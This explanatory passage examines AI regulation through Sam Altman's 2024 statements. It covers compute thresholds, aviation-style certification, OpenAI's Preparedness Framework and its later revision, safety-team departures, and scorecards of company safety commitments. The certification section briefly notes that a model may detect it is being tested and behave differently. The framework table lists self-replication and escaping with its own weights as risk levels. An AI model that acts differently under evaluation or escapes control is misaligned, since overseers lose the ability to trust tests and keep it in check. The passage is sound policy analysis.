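Altman said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach", and that governments could get AI wrong by doing "even a little too much" as well as by doing too little. Most of the California proposals he had seen concerned him, and he feared the states would all make their own rules. He thought policies such as auditing all of a company's source code, or looking at its weights one by one, were crazy. California's main bill would have relied on developers to test and certify their own models. It didn't call for either kind of inspection, and developers wouldn't have needed the state's approval to release their models.

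### What a compute threshold counts

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to correct it. So, roughly:

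training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model called Wren, with 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

Meta released a real model of about this size, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Training Wren takes about a third of that many operations, so its maker would have had nothing to report. If the larger Heron has a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, so both models would be covered.

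This method is attractive because the sum is easy to do in advance and leaves little to argue about. But the formula covers only the main phase of training. Afterwards developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks and can add a great deal of ability. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation, and this gives the small model abilities that its own count of operations doesn't reflect.

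On *All-In*, Altman based his test on the price of the computer rather than the amount of computation it did. If a finished data center costs $50,000 for each advanced chip in it, including the building and the cabling, $10 billion buys 200,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a leading chip of 2024 could do in practice, three months of training comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is six times Biden's trigger, and a $100 billion computer would reach sixty times the trigger in the same period.

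Probably nobody had a $10 billion AI computer in May 2024. Meta had recently described two clusters of about 24,000 chips each, which at the same price would be worth little more than $1 billion apiece. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, less than a twentieth of Altman's lower figure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion in three months. That isn't the price of one machine, but it suggests that Altman's lower figure would now cover the leading companies. His higher figure might still exempt most of them.

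OpenAI would have been among the first companies to cross either threshold, and a rule that starts so high is hard to describe as a trap for startups. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data center project that could cost as much as $100 billion.

His Friday answer is harder to reconcile with what he had said at Brookings on Tuesday, when he warned that a threshold might miss small but dangerous models. By Friday he accepted one that would miss nearly every model. He was answering a question about startups and plainly hadn't worked out the number, since "10 billion or more than 100 billion or whatever" covers a tenfold range. But his two aims need different thresholds. A regulator that wants to watch only the leaders has to raise its threshold as they buy bigger computers, while one that wants to catch every model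 able to help make a biological weapon has to lower it, as Altman had told the Senate, because better algorithms need less computing.

### How fast smaller models catch up

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and fitted them all to a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

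capability = k × log(training operations) + b

where k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, so that size was the main difference. It averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

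They called the result highly uncertain. They had only three families of Meta models to work with, which gave central estimates of about 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold improvement a year, and the full range ran from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They were most suspicious of the estimate of 20. The table below applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
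|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 20 times | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the middle rate, a developer with only enough computing power for Wren could match Heron after about eight months. At 50 times a year, it would take less than four months, and at the lowest rate in the range, the developer would never catch up.

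In July 2024, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which it sold as a small, cheap model. It scores 1.66 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4, which had been the best model in the world 16 months before. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

The stronger evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), to an OpenAI proposal to limit AI by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. That measure can also miss gains in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training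 with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

Anthropic's figure also counts reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the strongest Claude models had used more than 10²⁶. If he is right, the old threshold still covers those models, but it misses the ones just behind them, which in 2026 were far more capable than anything that existed when Biden signed his order.

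Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold based only on 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

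Four days earlier David Sacks, the *All-In* host, who had since left the White House, had attacked the same number. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10²⁵ is about a hundred times below the leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers that richer ones could easily absorb. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the first claim, since many leading models are less than ten times above the line. The claim about smaller developers is more serious, because at $2 an hour for each chip, and the same chip speed as before, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

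Altman's warning has therefore held up well. The "much smaller models" he mentioned are still far beyond a hobbyist's budget, but a threshold that looked high in 2024 missed important models two years later. The evidence also supports his preference for testing what a model can do, provided the tests work.

### Certifying an airplane

Altman modeled such tests on airplane certification. He told *All-In* that before an airplane is certified, "there's like a set of safety tests", which he distinguished from reading all of a company's code. A host described this as reviewing a model's output rather than its insides, and Altman agreed that this kind of testing made sense. Although a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in mid-air four months earlier, he added that he didn't think about an airplane when he boarded it and just assumed it would be safe.

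In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft, the factory's system for building it, and each finished aircraft. For a new design, the manufacturer and the FAA first settle which safety regulations apply. If the aircraft has a feature the regulations don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets each requirement, whether by test, analysis or inspection. The manufacturer does this work, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and the agency issues a type certificate if it is satisfied. Significant later changes to the design also need approval.

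The safety requirements for airliners are specific. A wing must bear, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Everyone must be able to leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which under FAA guidance means about once per billion flight hours.

Aircraft certification does cover a plane's internal workings, contrary to what Altman suggested. For flight-critical software, manufacturers normally follow an industry standard under which they must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, review the code, and show that their tests exercised its logic. The standard exists because testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. The FAA can examine all this evidence, so certification is closer to the audits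 Altman disliked than he seemed to realize.

AI developers couldn't supply the same evidence as aircraft makers even if they wanted to. Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand, and researchers can explain only parts of what the weights do. A regulator therefore has to rely more on testing outputs, and these tests are also less reliable than aviation's. Engineers know the loads that a wing will meet and have a good theory of how metal breaks. If testers fail to get dangerous instructions out of a model, somebody else may later succeed with a better prompt, extra training or new tools. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

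There is no accepted equivalent of the one-in-a-billion standard either, and tests become less useful as models improve. A regulator needs tests that the best models can still fail, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

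The difference in timing matters just as much. At Brookings, Altman said OpenAI releases a model in stages and studies the results at each one. It shows a preview, brings in outside testers, then opens the model to a few thousand users, perhaps a few million, and finally everyone. This is a sensible way to find problems that nobody predicted, but a new airliner must be shown to be safe before it carries paying passengers. If Altman wanted the aviation standard for models that could help to kill large numbers of people, OpenAI would have to finish the important tests before the first stage.

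### The 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, and Congress lets it delegate much of the work. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees review and approve its designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft.

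The 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful than the version it first described to the FAA.

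A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA didn't understand MCAS well enough to assess it independently. Boeing had given information about it piecemeal to separate groups of officials. A harsher House committee report in September 2020 blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work said they felt undue pressure.

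One of the inquiries, by an expert committee that the Transportation Department had appointed, found in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective part of a system with an excellent safety record. That record is real, and the FAA could hardly work without the manufacturers' expertise. Late in 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it, giving the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act for it and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

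An AI agency would face the same shortage, but worse, and would probably have to delegate a lot of testing. Boeing employees with delegated authority at least worked to public standards and had legal duties to a regulator that could revoke that authority. When OpenAI tested its own models in 2024, it chose the standards and answered to nobody outside the company for the results.

### Agency or statute

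An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, so Altman's choice between an agency and a law is partly a false one. The international agency he described on *All-In* would also need an agreement among governments, which is even harder to revise than an act of Congress. The practical question is how much detail legislators should fix in advance.

Altman has a good argument for leaving most of it to an agency. At Brookings he said he couldn't see how Congress would enact anything on AI at that point. If legislators can pass only one law in a decade, they would do better to create a body that can keep revising its tests than to write the tests themselves. The FAA already works this way when it issues special conditions, which let it deal with an unfamiliar design without waiting for Congress to vote.

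But agencies can be slow too. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule has the force of law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. At that pace, an AI agency's rules would go out of date several times before they were finished. Congress would have to give the agency clear permission to change technical standards faster. Seven weeks after the *All-In* interview, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

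Flexibility also makes an agency easier to influence. Changing a statute takes a public vote, but an agency can change its guidance after meetings that few people outside the industry attend. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical specialists at Boeing's urging, including on the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. An AI company might get an inconvenient test softened in the same way, without any legislator having to defend the change. A new president can go further and revoke a rule entirely, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's executive order with its 10²⁶ reporting rule.

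The most important duties, such as testing before release and keeping a model that fails off the market, are better in a statute, because once it has passed, a company has to persuade a legislature to undo it. Lobbying can still shape a statute before then, as OpenAI's efforts in Brussels had shown. An agency can update the details as they go out of date.

The state laws passed since then support this division. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nine months later Anthropic, which had supported the law, was recommending a threshold ten times lower, so Altman's estimate of 12 months was, if anything, too long. The duties to publish a safety framework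 and report serious incidents haven't become outdated in the same way, because they don't depend on how efficiently developers train their models.

The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold, but the European Commission can change it and can also include a model below it if the model's abilities justify that. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Altman asked the Senate for something similar in 2023.

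## May to August 2024: can AI companies police themselves?

No American agency could block an AI model in 2024, so OpenAI decided for itself when its models were safe to release. At Brookings on 7 May, Altman said OpenAI had supplemented its staged releases with outside red teamers, who tried to make a model misbehave before the public could use it, and more recently with audits. He expected to do more testing with the government on the next major model than on earlier ones. He didn't name the auditors or say what would happen if they objected.

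He also thought a company could release a model too late, because others would release something similar, perhaps with less care. Competition does limit what one company's caution can achieve. If OpenAI holds Heron back for six months and a rival sells an equally dangerous model after two, OpenAI loses six months of sales while protecting the public for only two.

Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, but Altman said that everyone was careful "not to run afoul of antitrust law". Competitors needed lawyers in the room when they talked. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a court might see a pact to delay the best products as a cartel. Sharing test methods is less risky, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023, does some of this. The yearly limit on capability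 that Altman had proposed in 2023 would go much further, so this form of self-policing would probably need a government's permission.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had written its own safety rules in December 2023. Its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta version, tracked four kinds of risk and rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each (OpenAI, 2023). The table gives the top two levels.

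| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds ways into well-defended systems without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons | Helps someone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the laboratory work through connected equipment |
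| Persuasion | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended research work that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research with no human help |

OpenAI scored each model twice. Testers first looked for the most harmful behavior they could get from it, using versions without safeguards and sometimes with extra training for the misuse they were studying. They then added the safeguards and repeated the tests. OpenAI could release the model only if this second score was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if the score was high or lower. The company promised to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted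 for better algorithms) more than doubled.

Suppose Heron scores high because it can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. OpenAI then trains it to refuse such requests and adds a filter. If the testers can no longer get useful instructions out of it, the score drops to medium and Heron can go on sale. The score depends on how hard the testers try to get around the safeguards. OpenAI described its thresholds as "speculative".

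A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which made recommendations. Altman, as chief executive, then made the decision on safety or chose someone else to make it. The board could overrule him, but the previous board had lost a power struggle with him only months earlier.

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model six days after the Brookings webinar. In July the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the Preparedness tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the results it published in August, GPT-4o scored low risk in three categories and just reached medium for persuasion, because its written arguments had beaten human ones in three of twelve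 comparisons. The release was within the rules. But if the *Post*'s account is right, any tester who found a serious problem would have been under pressure not to delay the launch.

### Promises in Seoul, departures in San Francisco

On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI and 15 other companies made similar promises to governments. The signatories included Google, Meta, Anthropic, G42 in the UAE and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

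This went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which had required companies only to test their models, not to stop. But each company would set its own limit and judge whether it had reached that limit.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to find out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. On 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch, both men announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote three days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

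On the day of Leike's post, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. For many, that was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

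Altman apologized, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company.

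The agreements may have damaged self-policing more than the departures did. In 2024 hardly anyone but OpenAI's employees could tell whether the company was following its Preparedness Framework, and it had, in effect, been paying them to keep quiet after they left.

On 28 May OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Altman was therefore helping to review a process in which he made the final decisions. He left the committee in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could now delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

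### The former directors and their replacements

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and had lost their seats on OpenAI's board. They wrote in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024 that they had joined the board hoping the company's unusual structure would be a model for others, but had since concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight of key decisions and safety procedures, and said that senior leaders had privately complained to them of "a toxic culture of lying". They wanted governments to start regulating, but warned that badly designed rules could protect the leading companies from competition, and that Altman's own calls for regulation might be self-serving.

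Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine four days later. They rejected the account of Altman's conduct, citing the investigation by outside lawyers, who had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the lawyers, the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

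Their reply is mostly about whether Altman behaved badly, but the former directors' main argument doesn't depend on that. Even if Altman had been perfectly honest, the board still couldn't have enforced its decision, because the investors and employees who opposed it had so much money at stake. Altman had drawn a similar lesson in March, when he told Lex Fridman that no company should be making these decisions.

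However, the lawyers' finding weakens the former directors' evidence. If the board didn't fire Altman over a safety problem, its defeat can't show that profit overrode safety. Toner's complaint was that the directors couldn't trust what Altman told them, which would hamper a board on any subject. No OpenAI board is yet known to have tried to stop the release of a dangerous model against its chief executive's wishes.

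### "I will pass"

Altman faced these questions on 30 May, when Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. According to a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Thompson raised Toner's claim that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. He said ChatGPT was a "low-key research preview" of a model that had already been available for about eight months, and that OpenAI had talked a lot with the board about the release plan it was moving towards.

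He didn't say that anyone had told the board about ChatGPT before it came out. His answer explains why OpenAI might not have thought the launch worth mentioning. That is a reasonable defence, but Toner's claim could still be true.

Thompson also asked him to convince the audience that OpenAI was safe without Sutskever and Leike. Altman pointed to the models it had released and to how much safer they had become since GPT-3. He thought moving the Superalignment researchers closer to other research teams would be "a very positive development". But OpenAI regarded the models it had released as fairly low-risk, and the Superalignment team's job had been to prepare for much more powerful ones.

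Earlier that day Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, had proposed that AI companies spend a dollar on safety for every dollar they spend on making models more powerful. "I don't know what that means," Altman said. He argued that much of the work that made GPT-4 useful had also made it safe, because users want a model to do the task without causing harm. He compared this to an airplane, which has to reach its destination without crashing.

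He has a point about a product like ChatGPT, where training a model to follow instructions serves both purposes. His point is weaker for the Superalignment team, which worked on a problem that customers didn't have yet and wouldn't pay anyone to solve. It also creates a problem for OpenAI's promise to give that team 20% of its computing power, because nobody can check whether the company kept that promise without separating safety work from other work.

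Thompson then read out a remark Altman had made to *The New Yorker* eight years earlier, about letting "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new board that would govern OpenAI. Altman said he still believed something like that would be good. Thompson asked him to say more, and Altman replied, "I will pass."

### A right to warn

Five days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of whom signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to stop preventing staff from openly criticizing them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked the companies to promise not to punish employees who published confidential information about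 risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't protect them, because those laws mainly cover people who report crimes. In 2024 it was legal to release a frontier model after a week of testing. An employee who told a reporter about such a release would be breaking a contract to disclose something legal.

The last request is the hardest to grant, because companies have real secrets, including some that would help someone misuse a model, and employees can disagree in good faith about whether the other channels have failed. OpenAI said it agreed debate was important and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline, though that might not reassure an employee whose concern is about the chief executive.

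### The senators' letters

On 22 July Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues wrote to Altman. One of the four, Peter Welch, had questioned him at the 2023 hearing. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the 20% promise, stop enforcing the agreements that banned criticism, and let government agencies test its next major model before release.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote the company's formal reply. Altman responded publicly about ten days after the letter. He said OpenAI had cancelled the contract terms in question and was working with the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, to give it early access to OpenAI's next model. He also said the company was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

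In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the computing power for one problem, the control of superintelligence, but Altman now counted safety work across the whole company. By his own account in Geneva, that category has no clear boundaries. If it includes training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI might have met the target without giving Leike's former colleagues any more chips.

He did keep his promise of early access. At the end of August the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. The agreements gave the institute no power to stop a release.

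Other members of Congress focused on OpenAI's staff. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that the company's contracts discouraged employees from going to federal authorities. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman for proof that the contracts no longer did so. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked how OpenAI handled whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

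Gary Marcus, who had sat beside Altman at the 2023 hearing, had by then lost patience with him. In the *Guardian* on 3 August, he recalled Altman telling the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus called this less than the full truth, because Altman owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI. He also contrasted Altman's public support for regulation with OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. He wanted an international research effort on safe AI, like the physics laboratory CERN. In a book the following month, he argued that AI companies expect the public "to absorb all the negative externalities" of their products, such as fraud with cloned voices, "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*).

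Altman's stake in OpenAI, held through Y Combinator, was indirect, and OpenAI's website already mentioned it. Still, he had let the senators think he had nothing to gain, and they seemed to like him for it. Marcus's argument about who bears the losses is more important. A company that keeps the profits from a risky release but pays for little of the damage will tend to take too many risks, even if its executives are honest.

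### How OpenAI rewrote its framework

A company can change a voluntary framework whenever it likes, and OpenAI changed its own in April 2025. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the high and critical levels. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy and must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021.

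The definition of self-improvement became much more exact. A model reaches the high level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant with a mid-career engineer's skills. It reaches the critical level if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 figure. OpenAI says it will halt development of a model at the critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

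Persuasion no longer qualified for tracking. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting the same thresholds.

Altman had named three dangers to the Senate in 2023: self-copying, new biological agents and manipulation. OpenAI's framework now tracked only the biological one. It was much closer to the shorter list he gave on *All-In*, which was biological weapons and self-improvement.

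OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". That is a fair aim, since a company with limited staff can't test for everything. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the old critical level was a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Terms of service wouldn't be much use against such a model, and a company that has stopped testing for this ability might not notice it developing. The post argued that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

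The revision also changed which models OpenAI could release. Fortune reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas its old limit was medium. The old limit applied after safeguards, so under either version OpenAI could sell a model with dangerous abilities once its safeguards worked well enough. But the old rule required OpenAI to retest the model with safeguards in place and get a score of medium. The new one requires OpenAI to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives more discretion to the people who want to release the model.

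Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly admitting that it was adjusting its requirements. Altman reasoned the same way at Brookings, where he worried about releasing too late. If every company loosens its limits when a competitor does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

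Regulation had the opposite effect. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document sets risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", the same four risks that the EU's code tells its signatories to assess. OpenAI had stopped tracking manipulation when the choice was its own, but included it again in this document, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

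### Scoring the White House commitments

OpenAI is one company, and 2024 was an unusually bad year for it. Two projects have compared it with others.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red teamers or ran a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it had promised. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

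OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, for which 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this category, 17% and 23%, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many got those points because they made no models that produce either. Such a company got four of the 30 points this way, equal to Apple's total score.

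One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its model weights well gets a zero if it doesn't disclose how. They also used no press reports or leaks, so the *Washington Post*'s account of the rushed GPT-4o tests and Vox's reporting on the exit agreements couldn't lower OpenAI's score. They gave companies credit for good steps even when the companies' other actions contradicted them. They published a justification for every point, so readers can easily check where a company hasn't explained how it keeps a promise. The scores don't measure how well OpenAI tests a model. Nobody scored the companies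 before they signed the commitments, so the results can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

In July 2024, for the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting. The later study found broadly the same.

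### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, addresses the harder question of whether what the companies do is good enough. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from their publications, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas covering 37 indicators, with no fixed weight for any indicator. Each company's overall grade is the average across the six areas.

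Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI led in risk assessment, with a C+, and did best at sharing information, with a B-. Its worst grade was for preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which the Superalignment team used to work on. It got a D+ there, the highest any company got.

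OpenAI came top in the White House study and got a C from the institute, and both results can be right. The study gives a point for a published red-teaming exercise, while the institute's experts can decide that the exercise was too weak. They can also consider news reports, so a scandal can affect the grade.

That freedom makes the grades less exact than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 points below the C+ boundary. The institute had added a panelist and two indicators since the previous edition, one on military work and one on how companies respond to serious incidents, and either change could move a score by that much. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, though a company could reject that statement and still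 test its models carefully.

The index is more convincing where it records whether a company has taken a specific action. Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 but still hadn't by June 2026. Mistral had made the same promise, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Readers can check this finding without relying on the institute's grades by comparing the old and new versions of each framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

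Neither project could inspect a company's internal practices. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. It could see who makes OpenAI's decisions because the company publishes that. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove leadership's power to reject that advice.

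## August to September 2024: the California safety bill OpenAI opposed

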